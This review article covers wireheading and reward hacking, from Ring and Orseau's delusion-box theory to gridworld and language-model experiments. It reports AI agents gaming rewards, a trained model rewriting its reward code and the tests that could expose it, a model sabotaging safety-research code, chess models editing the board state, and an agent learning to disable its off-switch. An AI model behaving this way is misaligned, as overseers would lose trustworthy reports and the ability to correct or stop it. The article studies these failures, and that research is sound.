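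Ring and Orseau's argument covers only agents that choose actions by their value equation, unlike Carnot's limit on efficiency, which is proved for every heat engine that runs between two given temperatures. Treating the argument as a prediction about every system can therefore mislead. A better Q-learning program may come to choose the same actions as an agent that follows the equation, or it may become very good at cleaning without ever discovering its reward register.

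Hibbard saw part of this gap and, at the end of his paper, called for combining the theory of ideal agents with Pei Wang's work on systems that have limited knowledge and computing resources. Even with a combined theory, designers could not tell what goals a trained program has without also studying how its training shaped it.

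## What agents that were built have shown

From 2016, researchers built small worlds in which a learning program could falsify its own reward or observations, and the standard algorithms of the time did so. Language models have since cheated on many tests, but there are few cases of one taking control of its reward. Most of this work bears on one claim, that a reward-seeking agent will use a delusion box if it believes strongly enough that it can (Ring and Orseau's Statement 1).

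### From theory to experiment

The formal papers reached mainstream machine learning through Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The group came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and it listed five practical research problems, one of which was reward hacking. It treated wireheading as one form of reward hacking and cited the earlier work for particular points:

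- Ring and Orseau's delusion paper, for demonstrating reward hacking in a model environment.
- Hibbard's 2012 paper and a later one by Dewey, for variants of reinforcement learning that avoid certain kinds of wireheading.
- Dewey's 2011 paper, as one of five sources for the term "wireheading".

In its section on reward hacking, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) suggests rewarding an agent for the future states it anticipates, so that a plan to overwrite the reward function scores badly before the agent carries it out. Dewey made the same argument in 2011, but the paper cites Hibbard and the 2016 work on self-modification instead, and it does not discuss Dewey's value learner.

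"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces wireheading to the fact that something physical has to compute every reward, even the score of a board game. The paper also describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. This is self-delusion, although the paper lists it under a different cause, the agent's imperfect view of its goal.

Because most research on the problem had been theoretical, some researchers proposed experiments with more realistic delusion boxes. One could attach a box to any reinforcement-learning task, but they preferred worlds where a box arises naturally. In a detailed physics simulation, for example, an agent might alter the light around it to distort what it sees.

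### A small AIXI that rewires its sensors

The software demonstration *AIXIjs* puts a scaled-down version of AIXI in a maze. One tile dispenses ordinary reward, and another lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later observation carries the largest reward the software can safely represent, roughly 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead by sampling possible futures.

At first, the agent searches for the dispenser. Once the self-modification tile is within six steps, it goes straight to the tile instead. From then on, every action brings the same enormous reward, and the agent does nothing useful.

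This is wireheading in the strict sense, and the agent plans it from a model of its world, as agents do in the theory. It heads for the tile before ever standing on it, so it cannot have learned the move by being rewarded for it. Its model must already have included the tile's effect, whereas Ring and Orseau assume in their argument that an agent discovers such an effect for itself.

The size of the reward also makes this an easy test. Ring and Orseau kept rewards between 0 and 1, so their agent might need to be fairly sure of the box before using it. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a reward of 10¹⁶ has an expected value of 10,000, so almost any degree of belief in the tile would be enough. The demonstration includes no count of runs or success rate, and its designer built the maze to illustrate the argument.

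Another demonstration in the same software shows how a prior can prevent discovery. The agent starts out almost certain that the neighbouring squares are traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever, compared with 1 for waiting. The maze contains no traps, but the agent stays in its corner for the whole run, so it would never have reached a self-modification tile either.

### Learning to prefer a false reward

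A Q-learning program has no model to plan with, so it can learn to prefer a false reward only after coming across one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) tested whether this would happen in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They gave every square of a 25-square grid a true reward, which measures what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the program receives. Both rewards are 0.9 on the goal squares and 0.1 on empty squares. On one corrupt square, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

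They compared ordinary Q-learning with two alternatives. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. A quantilizer picks at random among options whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always taking the best. Each program ran 100 times for a million steps, with these average rewards per step at the end:

| Program | Observed, one goal square | True, one goal square | Observed, four goal squares | True, four goal squares |
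|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.009 | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt square, although an uncorrupted square gave nearly as much reward. Adding goal squares did not change this, because the corrupt square still had the highest observed reward.

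The quantilizer did better because it sometimes settled on a goal square. With four goal squares and one corrupt square above the threshold, a random choice among them should give an average true reward of 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72, close to the measured 0.74. With one goal square, it should give 0.45, and the quantilizer got 0.38. Raising the threshold to 0.5 and 0.8 reduced the measured reward to 0.13 and 0.05. The calculation does not explain this drop, because the same two squares pass every threshold.

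Everitt and colleagues also prove that, in worlds with many good states, a suitable quantilizer loses no more than about 0.06 per step on average if at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state and stay there, which is rarely possible outside small test worlds.

The corrupt square can represent a faulty sensor, a loophole in the rules or a hijacked reward channel, because the program cannot distinguish between them. The experiment therefore shows a learner seeking out a false reward, not creating one. The learner acquired this behaviour through reinforcement, without any planning. The researchers left open what happens if the agent's actions can change how the reward is corrupted, as building a delusion box would.

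### The bucket in the tomato garden

An experiment at DeepMind came closer to the delusion box. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues, including Orseau, designed nine small worlds for testing safety problems. Each world has a reward that the program receives and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. In some worlds the two are identical.

In one world, the agent waters tomato plants by walking onto them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward depends on how many plants look watered. When the agent steps onto a square containing a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and all the plants look watered, though none has changed. The hidden score counts the plants that really are watered.

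Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. Rainbow descends from the Q-learning program that played Atari games, and A2C adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants, which earned them high reward but a poor hidden score. This result excludes the worst quarter of each algorithm's 20 runs.

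This is self-delusion, and the researchers identify it with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The program falsifies its view of the garden, and its reward depends on that view. It can then no longer see the garden's true state, as Ring and Orseau expected of their goal-seeking agent. But both algorithms found the bucket by exploring rather than by planning from a model, and the reward reinforced going back. A single square in a small garden is much easier to find by chance than a long sequence of exact movements.

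Blaming the program may seem unfair, because nothing in its observations or reward tells it that the bucket only changes what it sees. As Leike and colleagues point out, the square might equally contain a clever sprinkler that waters every plant. The experiment shows that a program can learn through training to use a delusion box and keep using it, but not that the program understands what it has found.

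The same collection includes a boat race in which the program earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. Both algorithms moved back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. This is reward hacking without wireheading or self-delusion, because the program's observations of the track are accurate and the reward channel delivers exactly what the rule specifies.

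Another world tests a simple kind of self-modification. A flask of whisky gives the program 5 points but makes 90% of its later actions random, which delays its arrival at a gold coin worth 50. The program loses 1 point per step, so drinking the whisky raises its total score only if the random actions add fewer than five steps. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with a different learning rule, Sarsa, learned to walk around the flask.

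The difference is that Q-learning estimates the value of the best behaviour as if the program could carry it out even when drunk, while Sarsa estimates the value of what the program will actually do. This resembles the distinction between ignorant and realistic agents in the 2016 theory of self-modification, where an ignorant agent wrongly assumes that its present policy will choose its later actions. However, the whisky does not change the reward function, so the experiment does not test whether an agent would protect its goals.

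### Language models in the same garden

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these worlds into text and gave them to four language models without further training. The prompts showed the grid and listed the possible actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. In the tomato garden, the average scores were:

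| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the large gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the observation channel, which would be self-delusion. The scores are weak evidence of this. The highest possible observed reward is about 55, so even GPT-5-mini was far from spending the whole episode under the bucket. A model that occasionally wandered onto the bucket square without knowing its effect would also produce a gap.

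Their results in another world show why scores alone can mislead. One square has a chance of switching the agent off, and the hidden score is high if the agent does not avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score of 41.27 suggested good behaviour, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off square for an object to collect. When it was stuck there, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

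In the boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares, as the older algorithms had. Its reasoning text described this movement, but the model continued it. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, so part of its failure came from a lack of information about the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without that instruction.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the reward in some of the worlds. The observed reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They suggest that an already competent model settles on the first strategy that earns reward and stops looking for a safer one. This training did not include the tomato garden, so whether training on reward would lead a language model to prefer the bucket remains open.

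### Editing the reward itself

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested wireheading more directly in 2024. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The final test, which was not used in training, gave the model access to a mock-up of the code that computed its reward.

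The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A control model without the special training never tampered in 100,000 trials. The trained model's rate would have produced about 137 cases in that many trials, so the training clearly made a difference.

This is seizure of the reward channel, because the model changed the reward calculation instead of finding a loophole in it. Everitt and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2019, using "reward tampering" only for influence on the reward process itself, not for gaming a reward function. The model had never earned a reward for this particular edit, so it must have worked out from the code what to change. But training had reinforced a broader habit of gaming its tasks, so both planning and reinforcement contributed.

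*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that this training was artificial and may not resemble anything that happens naturally. It also notes that neither retraining the model to stop gaming the earlier tasks nor training it to be harmless eliminated the tampering. The experiment therefore shows that a model can go from gaming tasks to tampering, but not how often ordinary models would do so.

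The same review considers a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues in which language models had to beat a strong chess program. Some changed the stored position of the pieces instead of winning by legal moves, which closely resembles the chess example from the theory of self-modification. These models tampered with the record of the game, not with a reward they were receiving, so their behavior is closer to reward hacking than to wireheading. The review rates the evidence as only weakly supportive, partly because of doubts about the prompts.

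A language model that grades its own work has a shorter path to reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives a formal condition under which such a model should manipulate its score. An ordinary action affects what the model observes only by changing the state of the world, whereas a wireheading action changes the observation directly. If manipulation always yields a reward of 1, and honest work yields at most some smaller number *r*, then with a discount factor γ the two are worth

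1/(1 − γ) and at most *r*/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, manipulation is worth 10 and honest work is worth at most 8. This is Statement 1 applied to an agent that is already certain the box will work. The incentive exists when the condition holds, but a trained model may not respond to it.

### Cheating in ordinary training and testing

Later research at Anthropic used training methods closer to those companies use for their products. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

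When the researchers told the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The wider misbehaviour therefore depended on how the training presented the cheating, not on the cheating alone.

Some of the cheats made the test software report success whether or not the program worked. They fall between reward hacking and wireheading because the reward formula stays the same but the report it relies on is false, as when a robot vacuum cleaner jams its dust sensor at 1. The model first learned about these cheats from text, and reinforcement then made them common. A universal agent that had read about such a cheat would not need reinforcement before using it.

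Most evidence about coding agents concerns plain reward hacking. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent can pass all the tests only by violating the instructions, so a perfect score proves that it cheated. The benchmark is a version of the "trip wire" that Amodei and colleagues recommended in 2016, a weakness introduced deliberately to detect agents that exploit it. It measures whether an agent cheats, but not whether the agent is pursuing the score, the task or its user's approval.

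*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* also argues that the field has no theory of when and why such cheating happens, and draws on criminology for one. Ring and Orseau's thresholds partly answer the question for ideal agents by showing when faking benefits the agent, but they cannot be used to predict which of the available cheats a trained model will find or attempt.

Çağatan and Zhao observe that researchers have found most recent cases of reward hacking by probing finished models. Their examples include 2025 work by METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems. Because these models are large, expensive and proprietary, retraining them for a controlled comparison is usually impractical. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a model cheats because training reinforced the habit or because it worked out the cheat from the task at hand.

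If a coding agent tries to find out how its work is scored, it is seeking knowledge that an agent planning to control its score would need, but it is not taking control of a reward channel.

### Predictions that remain untested

None of these experiments tests Statement 6, that an optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves like a survival agent. The closest is the off-switch world in the DeepMind collection. The agent must cross a square that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode, but it can first take a longer route over a button that disables the mechanism. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions.

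A2C's behaviour shows that training for reward can teach a program to protect its own operation. But its world has no delusion box, and nothing in it can replace the program. A proper test might add to the tomato garden a repairman who occasionally comes to take away the bucket or restore the original program, and measure whether an agent that had discovered the bucket learned to keep him out. The agent in *AIXIjs* became idle after changing its sensors, but nothing in its maze threatened to undo the change, so this does not contradict Dewey's prediction that such an agent would gather resources and prevent interference.

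The claimed advantage of value learners has not been tested on a trained system either. The small 2016 simulation of value reinforcement learning gave the agent suitable beliefs in advance. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent that treats reward as evidence about the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible, even if few states are corrupt. For example, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower sees the same high reward as it would if showers were truly valuable.

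"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) suggests letting the agent learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else. If a robot's sensor wrongly registers high reward in the shower, someone outside could tell the robot that standing there is worthless, and the robot could compare this with its own reading. The paper proves that enough reliable cross-checks solve the problem, but its experiments tested only the reward-seeking programs and the quantilizer.

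Companies train language models with a method loosely related to value learning. A separate program learns to predict people's judgments and then supplies the reward for training the language model. Çağatan and Zhao note that the language model often learns to exploit errors in those predictions, which is reward hacking. This is a poor test of Dewey's proposal, because such training usually treats the predicted judgments as the reward itself, while Dewey's agent would remain uncertain about the right utility function and keep learning about it.

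No one has tested the numerical predictions either. To measure how certain an approximate AIXI has to be before it tampers, an experimenter could cap the reward in the *AIXIjs* maze at 1, then vary the ordinary reward and the agent's initial belief in the self-modification tile. The same maze could test the knowledge-seeking agents, which the software has so far exposed to noise but not to a delusion box. Hibbard's world of three true-or-false variables would also be small enough to run with an agent that has to learn the model itself.
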